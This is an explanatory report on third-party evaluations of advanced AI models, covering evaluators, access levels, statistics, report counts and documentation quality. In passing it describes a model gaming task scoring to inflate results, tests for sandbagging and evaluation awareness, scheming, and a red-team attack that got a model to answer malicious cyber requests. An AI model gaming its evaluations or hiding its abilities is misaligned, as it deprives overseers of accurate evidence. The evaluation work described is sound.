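# Third-party evaluations of AI models

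## Who evaluates AI models and what access they get

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In less structured evaluations, a biologist might spend days trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, or a security researcher might look for a way around its filters. Developers rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model. Governments and customers also rely on them, often with no way to check them.

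The company that builds a model usually tests it first. A first-party evaluation is a test that the developer runs and reports itself. The results mostly appear in a system card, a document that the developer publishes with the model to describe its test results and safety measures. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and present the evidence. A third-party evaluation is a test or assessment by an organisation that neither built the model nor belongs to its developer.

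Developers know their own systems best, but outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

Some cases fall between the two. Developers often pay outside testers, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, puts contracted work in a separate "second-party" category. This report counts paid contractors as third parties because they are still separate organisations, but the payment is relevant to how far to trust their results. A strict second-party category would include much well-known work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or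 in credits for using its models, though some decline it and no payment depends on the result. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no compensation for its evaluations but accepts free access and usage from developers.

In a joint test, the developer and the outside evaluator share the work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a joint test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and experts at a British government institute devised the attack that got the model to answer them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). These assessments technically count as third-party evaluations, although each company had a commercial interest in how its rival's model looked.

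### The evaluators

The best-known government institutes that test advanced models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test some models before release.

Among the nonprofits, METR studies how well models work on their own. It is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio works on biological risk and has a test of practical virology. Epoch AI runs benchmarks on released models and tracks trends.

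University groups mostly test publicly available models. Stanford's HELM project runs many models through the same benchmarks, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard does something similar for AI agents, which use tools over many steps. Commercial testers do comparable work for paying customers. Artificial Analysis compares models on quality, speed and price, while Vals AI focuses on professional tasks such as law and finance. Other companies work for the developers, as the security firm Irregular did when it assessed GPT-5.

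Third-party evaluation of AI models is recent. The oldest evaluation METR lists is from March 2023, when its team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes that November. A year later, a group of governments founded an international network of these institutes, which now has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. The two institutes and the network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for new third-party evaluators.

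### One evaluation from start to finish

The guide covers the simplest kind of evaluation, in which software grades the answers. An evaluator might want to know, for example, how well a new model can troubleshoot laboratory work in virology. The evaluator should first define that skill in writing, including whether it covers reading a photograph of a failed experiment, and then look through existing benchmarks. If every leading model already scores near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. If the questions are on the internet, they may have been in the model's training data, and a high score may reflect only memorization.

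Secret questions avoid that problem, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, evaluators have to send the questions there, where the developer could see them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore need privacy, as developers do. OpenAI has offered some testers an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data.

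The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, limits on attempts and length, and grading. For multiple-choice questions, it may be a few lines of code. For an agent that works for hours, it determines how the model keeps track of earlier steps and whether it can retry a failed command. The choice of harness can affect whether a model finishes a task at all.

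The evaluator then works on elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can by rewording instructions, giving it more room to reason, or changing its tools. The evaluator may keep adjusting until the set-up happens to suit the final questions. To prevent this, the network recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, and describes failing to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. With 400 questions, the evaluator might use 4 for early experiments and 296 for tuning, and look at the last 100 only for the final score.

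How hard evaluators should try to get the best performance from a model depends on the claim they are testing. According to OpenAI, estimating what a model can do at its best requires the strongest credible set-up, while comparing models requires the same tasks, budget and scoring for each, with harnesses fixed in advance. A fair comparison can therefore understate what both models can do.

Evaluators do a small trial run before the full one to catch bugs. The early scores are also worth comparing with published ones, because the company hosting the model may serve a degraded version. In the full run, evaluators ask the model each question several times, because its answers vary, and keep complete logs that include the exact model version and settings.

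Code can grade multiple-choice answers. For open answers, evaluators often use a second language model with a detailed marking scheme, and they should check a sample of its marks against human judgement. Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are combined. A model that gets a question right one time in five will pass 67% of the time if it has five independent attempts and needs only one success.

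Human reviewers also have to read what the model did. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

Now suppose that the model answers 70 of the 100 held-back questions correctly, with one attempt at each. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. A rival that scores 76% is not clearly better, though a question-by-question comparison may separate the two more sharply. Repeating the questions helps less than one might expect. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, n the number of questions and K the number of attempts at each.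 Then

variance of the score = [ variance of pᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K ] / n

More attempts reduce only the second term. The first term depends on which hundred questions were drawn, and only more questions will reduce it. Reserving three quarters of a benchmark for tuning therefore has a drawback, because it leaves fewer questions for the evaluation itself. The network treats this split as a rule of thumb.

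The last step is the report. OpenAI recommends that it state the claim being tested, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating or broken questions. If the model is unreleased, the developer usually sees the report first. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that require assessors to get its written approval before publishing and that classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. These terms in effect give the company a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication.

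### Levels of access

An evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on the access the developer gives it. In their survey of the field at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators have the same access as any customer. Through the public interface, an evaluator can establish how the product and its safeguards behave for users, but the underlying model's abilities are harder to judge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's abilities, and that request limits may leave too few answers for a reliable score. Evaluators with only public access also can't warn of problems until after the model is released.

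Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. METR evaluated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, without company involvement.

A smaller group of evaluators gets a checkpoint, one saved version of a model, before release, when their findings can still change what the developer does. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which developers fixed before launch. However, the checkpoint may differ from the released version, so the results may not quite describe the product. Models also keep changing after launch. UK AISI has suggested testing at other times too, such as when a model in training outperforms the previous best model or when a developer connects a released model to new tools.

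Safeguards interfere with measuring a model's ability, so developers sometimes give evaluators a version without them. A "helpful-only" model answers any request, even a harmful one, and the developer can also switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. If such a model still cannot plan a virology experiment, refusal is not the reason, so the evaluator has some evidence about the upper limit of its ability. OpenAI gave testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of GPT-5 both with and without safeguards. An evaluator who has both versions can also estimate how much the safeguards achieve.

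Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer helps evaluators judge whether the model is trying. A model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or behave well because it recognizes that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores could block its deployment or lead its developer to remove what it knew. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. This made the correct answers less reassuring than they would have looked alone. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

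Some evaluators want to look inside the model. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words can often read off the model's chance of choosing each multiple-choice answer, which removes the second term of the variance above. Full access to the internal computations could expose behaviour that no amount of questioning would find, but it also raises the risk that somebody steals the model. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted full access on a closed model.

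Developers may give evaluators internal documents about the training data, the company's own test results or the design of its safeguards. Full reports and transcripts let an evaluator judge whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, as well as judge the model itself. But developers can disclose much less. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which METR received only OpenAI's assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

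Outside evaluators get the most access in an embedded assessment, where they have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They can examine how the company uses its models internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses this internal use.

What evaluators can do at any of these levels of access also depends on how much time they have. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. If they find no dangerous ability in that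 time, this is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the tests, check whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, or examine how the developer reasoned from the results to the decision to release the model. An assessor who works only from documents learns how the developer meant a safeguard to work but may miss how it fails in practice.

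Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods. Examples include METR's and Apollo's own test suites and attempts to break a model's safeguards. A conclusion deserves more confidence if two teams reach it by different methods, but such work takes longer and needs experts who are scarce. Supplementation means that outsiders contribute specialist knowledge or extra staff to the developer's internal testing, for instance in biosecurity or areas that involve classified knowledge. Outside assessors are hardest to tell apart from the developer's own staff when they do this kind of work.

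OpenAI divides its external testing in a similar way. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints, which is close to what the Forum means by robustness.

Methodology reviews are a form of confirmation. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks instead. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

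In expert probing, specialists use a model on tasks from their own field and answer structured questions about it. For GPT-5, biologists tested a helpful-only version on scenarios they devised and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used these scores as evidence in its own assessment, so the probing was mostly a supplement to that assessment.

The Forum counts more people as outsiders than is usual. It allows a developer's own employees to carry out a robustness assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, though this is a first-party evaluation. Both schemes also cover only work that a developer has chosen to support, which leaves out METR's tests of DeepSeek's models and most evaluations by university groups and commercial leaderboards.

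## How much third-party evaluation there is

Outside evaluators published at least 449 reports on the most advanced AI models between March 2023 and August 2026, or nearly eleven a month. The count, by Stephen Casper and colleagues in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), includes reports from government institutes, academic groups and evaluation organisations.

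The researchers also split the reports into 1,120 individual findings, about two and a half per report, to learn whether companies act on what outsiders find. They classified 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a safety hazard, judging by developers' own published safety frameworks. The other four fifths could still include worrying results, since a result about language models in general would not be counted among the 211.

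The 449 reports are a minimum, because evaluators also do work that they never publish or that appears only as a few paragraphs in a developer's system card. Each report counts once, whether it is a short note on one model or a study that took months.

The number of institutions involved gives some idea of how fast the field has grown. No government had an AI safety institute in March 2023. By late 2024 enough existed to form the international network, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since then. Evaluators have also gained more access to models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had promised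 light regulation. That autumn, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

All this probably means more testing, but not necessarily more published reports. A new institute may spend its first years hiring, and an agreement to test a model before release may not require anyone to publish the results.

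### One evaluator's reports, year by year

METR's dated list of its evaluation reports has one from 2023, three from 2024 and nine from 2025, but only two from the first nine months of 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Judging by the list alone, METR appears to have cut back its testing sharply.

METR's list of reports has no entries from late November 2025 to late June 2026, but METR was still measuring models during that time and had mostly changed how it publishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, mentions new time horizon measurements for Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR put these measurements on a single page that it keeps updating. None of the five models appears on the list of reports, and neither does GPT-5.4, which METR also tested.

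METR's main test was also becoming too easy for the best models. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. METR expanded the set, but by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of the new tasks too. Measuring stronger models required much longer tasks, which are slow to build because someone has to find out how long skilled people need for each one.

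Meanwhile, METR took on work that produces fewer but larger reports. It reviewed developers' own risk assessments and ran two risk assessment exercises of its own, in February to March and August to October 2026. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report. That report counts as one publication, the same as METR's report on GPT-4o.

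The same problem probably affects the Belfer Center total. A web page that adds a new model every few weeks might count as one report or none, depending on the counting rules. If other evaluators move from separate reports to regularly updated charts and longer investigations, as METR has, the number of reports could fall even as the amount of work rises.

### Scores in public databases

Counting individual test scores gives much larger numbers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

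The run data come from a database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) and designed to bring scattered scores into one format. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, what the score means and any known settings. Software converts the logs of three common evaluation programs into this format, and volunteers add results from leaderboards and papers. Reuel and colleagues then merge different names for the same model, attach a description of the benchmark where one exists, and use the contributor's label to mark each result as coming from the developer, an outsider or both together. If nobody has published a score, the EvalEval Coalition, the group of more than 500 people behind the project, leaves the entry empty rather than estimating the result.

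Even the number of models depends on this cleaning. In May 2026 the underlying database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, nearly four times as many models as the corpus Reuel and colleagues described in June. Some of the difference may come from names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which can refer to the same model but are counted as three until someone merges them.

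The live EvalEval Coalition site later listed 134,652 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 92% of them third-party and 8% first-party. The June paper had 50,461, so the collection grew to more than two and a half times that size within months. This does not show that testing increased, because contributors can load years of old results at once. One family of benchmarks on the site, aiXamine, contains 311 benchmarks.

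The corpus is also sparse. Testing all 5,816 models on all 635 benchmarks would give about 3.7 million model-benchmark pairs. The corpus has results for 49,865 of them, or 1.4%, an average of between eight and nine benchmarks per model.

For 98.2% of those pairs, only one party had reported a result. About 900 pairs had two or more sources, but many of these had only outside sources. Reuel and colleagues found just 180 pairs with both a developer's score and an independent one. For more than 99% of the pairs, then, readers cannot compare a developer's score with an independent one in the corpus.

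The true overlap is probably larger, because the corpus contains only what volunteers chose to contribute and what software could easily collect. Developers often publish scores in long documents that software parses poorly, so a second score that exists only in such a document may be missing. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are overrepresented, and coverage is best for tests of a single model working with text. Uneven collection also affects the 92% figure, because leaderboards are much easier to collect than tables in a system card.

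The balance between developers and outsiders varies by subject. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of reporting on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The agentic share may be higher than the general one partly because agentic tests can be far more expensive to run. The safety figure understates developers' share of safety testing, because they run many safety tests on private questions that never become public benchmarks, and a database of public scores will miss most of them.

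These scores also represent very different amounts of work. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimated that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars for each of the 200,000 results. Their estimate covers only running costs and leaves out expenses such as failed attempts and human grading, but most entries clearly took less work than METR's risk assessment exercises, which took months. A thousand leaderboard scores can be very useful for choosing a model, but one such exercise may provide more evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

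### Outside tests in developers' own documents

System cards give a very different picture from the databases. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) identifies who carried out the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally. The remaining 166 or so average slightly more than two per card, and the same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers.

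So outsiders account for 92% of the scores in one collection and at most about a third of the evaluations in another. Both figures can be right because the collections are built differently. A leaderboard operator may run hundreds of models, including old and obscure ones, through the same questions, and every run adds entries to the database. A system card covers one new release, and the developer decides what to include. The system cards are the better guide to who tested a new model around the time of its release, but they are biased because they omit outside tests that the developer didn't know about or didn't want to cite.

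Outside testing is rarer still in the reports that accompany open-weight models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 such technical reports and found that eight included any third-party evaluation. Türkoğlu drew the 40 at random from 64 eligible papers, with each period from 2020 to 2026 represented. The eligible papers were found through the documentation for the 171 language-model designs that Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used software library, contained in November 2026.

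The standard for inclusion was low. The report on Mistral 7B, a French model from 2023, seems to have qualified because it mentions an independent human evaluation. Two language models did the coding, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every quotation they gave as evidence appeared in the report. No human has checked the coding. The first two models agreed fairly well on this kind of question, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

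Eight out of 40 is 20%, but the sample is small, so the share among similar reports could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to a third. Fourteen of the 40 reports date from 2023 or earlier, when few of today's evaluators existed, so current practice may be somewhat better. On the other hand, 80 of the 171 designs had no linked paper and could not enter the sample. Türkoğlu considers these the least documented, so practice across all the designs may be worse than in the sample.

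Developers of open-weight models usually publish a technical report with the model, and most independent testing is likely to come later. A model whose own report contains no outside evaluation may have dozens of leaderboard scores a month after release. But its developer had no outside check when deciding whether to publish the weights, which it can't take back.

There is little public test evidence for AI agents, either from third parties or from the companies that make them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of the 30 agents in one index had no published data from third-party testing, and 25 had no published internal safety results. Third-party results were thus slightly more common than internal ones. Only four of the agents had their own system card. Even thorough tests of the underlying model may miss problems caused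 by the tools and permissions an agent's developer adds.

### Which models get tested

Testing concentrates on models from a few American companies. US models, especially OpenAI's GPT models, dominate the database that Batzner and colleagues describe. Excluding human baselines, five companies made 23 of its 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

The 25 most-tested models account for about a quarter of all results, or roughly 2,000 results each. The remaining 22,000 or so models average about seven each. Many of these may be variants that few people use, so the lack of testing is not always a problem. But a business choosing a smaller model, or one developed mainly for a language other than English, may find almost no independent evidence.

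Some of this concentration comes from how the data was collected. Contributors add the results they can find, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage depends on what is available. A database with more Chinese-language leaderboards would presumably contain more results for Chinese models. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since evaluators have good reason to prioritize the most popular models.

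A company's cooperation matters more for deeper tests. Twelve of the 15 reports on METR's list come from partnerships with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR produced the other three without company involvement, and they cover Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. METR has no separate report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although it has measured the time horizon of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI has given it access to models.

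Closed models from companies that do not work with outsiders are therefore the hardest to assess in depth. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 should make closed models from three large American developers easier to assess, but they do not help with closed models from other developers. Chinese developers also tend to publish less about safety. Of the five Chinese agents in the index that the University of Cambridge describes, only one had a published safety framework or compliance standard.

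### The evaluators' capacity

The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party evaluation as a young field in which few organisations can carry out assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. The Forum's members are developers, who might have an interest in saying that qualified outsiders are scarce, but the same evaluators appear repeatedly in the system cards, which supports the claim.

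Governments have built some of the larger teams. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has assembled one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. The nonprofit METR reported in early 2026 that it was investing heavily in hiring and helping to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators.

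The evaluators behind system cards get their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds this funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Its data cover only disclosed funding, so the full set of sources could be more varied. If funding is as concentrated as it appears, a change in one large funder's priorities could affect several evaluators at once, and the developers who rely on them would have few other evaluators to turn to.

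## How well evaluations are documented

An expert can take days to judge whether a single test was any good, so researchers who study hundreds of evaluations at once tend to ask the easier question of whether each report gives enough detail for a reader to check the result. A detailed report can still describe a bad experiment, but without that detail readers have to take the result on trust.

### Reporting on social impacts

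*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of developers and outsiders on this question. It covers what more than 50 developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 papers, leaderboards and other sources that appeared after release. Of those 248 sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results on both their own and rival models.

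Volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report that didn't mention a topic got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. Concrete results with little explanation of the method got 2, and a score of 3 required enough detail to understand the test properly or repeat it. For energy use and spending, hardware details could earn a 1 if a reader could use them to estimate the amount. When two volunteers independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

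Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Reuel and colleagues reported nearly the same gap, 0.72 against 2.62, in the first version of the study, from November 2025, which had 65 fewer later sources.

The table shows how often developers covered each topic at release, how well they scored when they did, and how many third-party scores there were for comparison. The averages are calculated from the study's published quarterly scores.

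| Topic | Release reports covering it (of 186) | Developers' average where covered | Number of third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 | 2.0 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 1.2 | 164 |
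| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |

Scores varied a lot between developers. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while xAI's three releases scored 0 on every topic. Academic developers scored somewhat higher than companies, mostly because they reported more on energy use and unequal performance.

Developers' reporting has also become less detailed as the number of models has grown. The average score for release reports fell from about 0.84 in 2022 to 0.42 in the first nine months of 2025. The drop was steepest for environmental costs, from about 1.7 to 0.2. The average for bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, although it recovered in the last quarter of the data. New developers who never reported much could account for some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1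 and Llama 2, but only 1 for Llama 4. Meta did not follow the decline on environmental costs, where Llama 4 still scored 3.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people who build or test models, five of them at companies. One company employee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. Interviewees commonly said that evaluations need a business reason. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

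These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts. Following the interview guide, interviewers showed them the charts before asking what caused the trends, so the interviewees were explaining a decline they had just seen. Some may also have been guessing about companies other than their own.

### How much of the gap is real

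The comparison between 0.77 and 2.64 is less fair than it looks, because the study scores a developer's release report on all seven topics, with a 0 for each one it omits, but scores a third-party paper only on the topics it set out to study. If a system card and a third-party paper on bias cover bias equally well and neither mentions energy use, only the system card gets a 0 for energy use.

These zeros make up 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports, or about two thirds. Without them, developers average about 1.7, and their gap with third parties shrinks from about 1.9 points to 0.9. On bias, developers who report anything average 2.1, compared with about 2.8 for third parties. On financial costs the gap disappears, since third parties average only 1.0. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for differences between developers, countries and years, and it shows developers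 well behind on six topics. But it includes the same zeros, so it can't show whether developers would still be well behind without them.

Leaving out the zeros is arguably too generous to developers, because someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know about its privacy risks, and a system card that omits those risks is less useful. The zeros are good evidence that developers omit a great deal, but they don't measure how carefully developers describe the tests they do report.

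How the researchers chose third-party sources probably explains some of the remaining gap. They searched for papers on each topic, kept only the peer-reviewed ones, and added leaderboards and papers that team members suggested. Peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the method, which is most of what a score of 3 requires. An outsider's blog post making a vague claim about bias would have scored 1, but the search would probably have missed it. Papers that test many models also count many times, because each model gets its own score. The 2,719 third-party scores come from at most 231 sources, an average of about 12 scores each.

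Developers also seem to score higher in documents other than release reports. Their release reports alone average about 0.56, so the headline 0.77 appears to include later material, which would have to average roughly 2. Reuel and colleagues also observe that developers' later reports tend to be more thorough, though they have only 191 such scores. The type of document may therefore matter about as much as who wrote it. However, late reports are less useful. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, when many people had already chosen to use it.

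The study also leaves out METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because their work mostly covers other risks, such as biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) includes all three in a smaller comparison of 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Every report, whoever wrote it, gets a score from 0 to 2 for each of nine kinds of information that a reader would want, such as the test's limitations and the evaluators' access to the model.

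Third-party reports scored slightly higher on this measure, with the seven averaging about 0.98 and the 13 developer reports about 0.80. Third parties were much better at discussing the limitations of their work, averaging 1.7 against 1.1, but worse at describing who had done the evaluation. With only 20 reports, one or two unusual ones could change the averages noticeably. Google's Gemini 1.5 paper scored 1.44, higher than any third-party report, while the documents for DeepSeek-R1 and an early Mistral model scored 0.22.

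Reports scored lowest on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Every third-party report scored 0. Three developer reports scored 1, mostly for explaining the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison with the model. The omission is awkward for third parties, whose main advantage over developers is supposed to be independence. Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' access, computing resources or time, so readers often can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a month of work or a few days.

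Both studies measured only what the reports disclose. In the *Audit Cards* comparison, evaluators who state that nobody reviewed their work, and explain why, can get full marks for review.

### What only developers can report

Third parties can test a model for bias without help from its developer, but they can't learn from the model how many people labelled its training data, in which countries or for what pay. A journalist or a union might find out about conditions at one contractor. The social-impact data contain no third-party scores on the treatment of these workers, and only 8% of developers' release reports mention it.

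Evaluators can't learn much about the origin of a model's training data by testing the model. They can sometimes get it to repeat a passage it has memorized, which shows that the passage was probably in the data. This reveals little about the rest of the data or whether the developer had permission to use it.

Outsiders can measure the electricity that an open-weight model uses when it runs, but to estimate the energy used in training, they need to know at least how much computing the developer did. The third-party environmental scores reflect this, with 18 for Google's models, many of which are open-weight, and none for Anthropic's, all of which are closed. Some developers don't have all the relevant information either. One interviewee at a nonprofit that rents its computers told Reuel and colleagues that some providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". The location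 affects how much power the same computation consumes.

More third-party evaluation would therefore do little to improve reporting on these topics unless developers also disclosed more. They could most clearly do so for environmental impact, since many of them used to. Labour and privacy are harder to report on because there are few agreed methods for measuring them, and one company interviewee said that designing new methods takes an enormous amount of time.

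### Missing settings

A reader who wants to repeat a test needs to know how the evaluator ran it, since different settings can give the same model different scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the public scores in their large collection came with these settings. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

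Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% were missing at least one of the settings checked. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. The check didn't cover the exact hardware or the random seed, which someone might need to get an identical result, so a stricter check would have found even more missing.

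Third parties documented their evaluations somewhat better than developers did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, third-party entries had on average 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and developers' entries had 0.0%. This comparison is fairer than the one on social impacts because both sides reported on the same models and benchmarks.

These figures describe entries in a database, so a setting can be missing because the evaluator never published it or because the volunteer or software that added the score didn't copy it. Copying omissions probably lower developers' figures more, since software reads their long documents less easily than a leaderboard's logs. The 0.0% is good evidence that people can't repeat developers' tests using only the information in the database. It is weaker evidence that developers never publish their settings, and checking that would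 require reading the original documents for the 180 pairs.

The collection also has little information about the benchmarks themselves. Reuel and colleagues list 28 things a reader might want to know about a benchmark, including its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information, the equivalent of three of the 28 items.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because much of it reflects how the researchers built the collection. They took most descriptions of benchmarks from another project, which had descriptions for only 211 of the 635. The median benchmark therefore has no description, and it would score poorly even if its creators had written an excellent paper about it. Two of the 28 items were also empty for every benchmark: a link to a plan published before the test, and a note on whether anyone still maintains the benchmark.

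### Tests for chemical and biological risks

Documentation matters most where a wrong conclusion could be dangerous. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria include reporting how many questions the test has, who graded the answers, how human experts performed and what result would rule out a dangerous ability.

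In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other developers' reports would probably have scored worse. Two of the researchers independently scored the reporting of most tests, and all three settled disagreements together, then invited each company to object. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard.

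Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or said what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

Individual tests met far fewer criteria than this combined total. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. For Claude Opus 4 the best was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. The reports also had different strengths. All three included the same virology test, and Google's was the only report to give labelled confidence intervals for it, but also the only one to leave out the scores of human experts. Each company could have improved its report considerably just by including details that the others reported.

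Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

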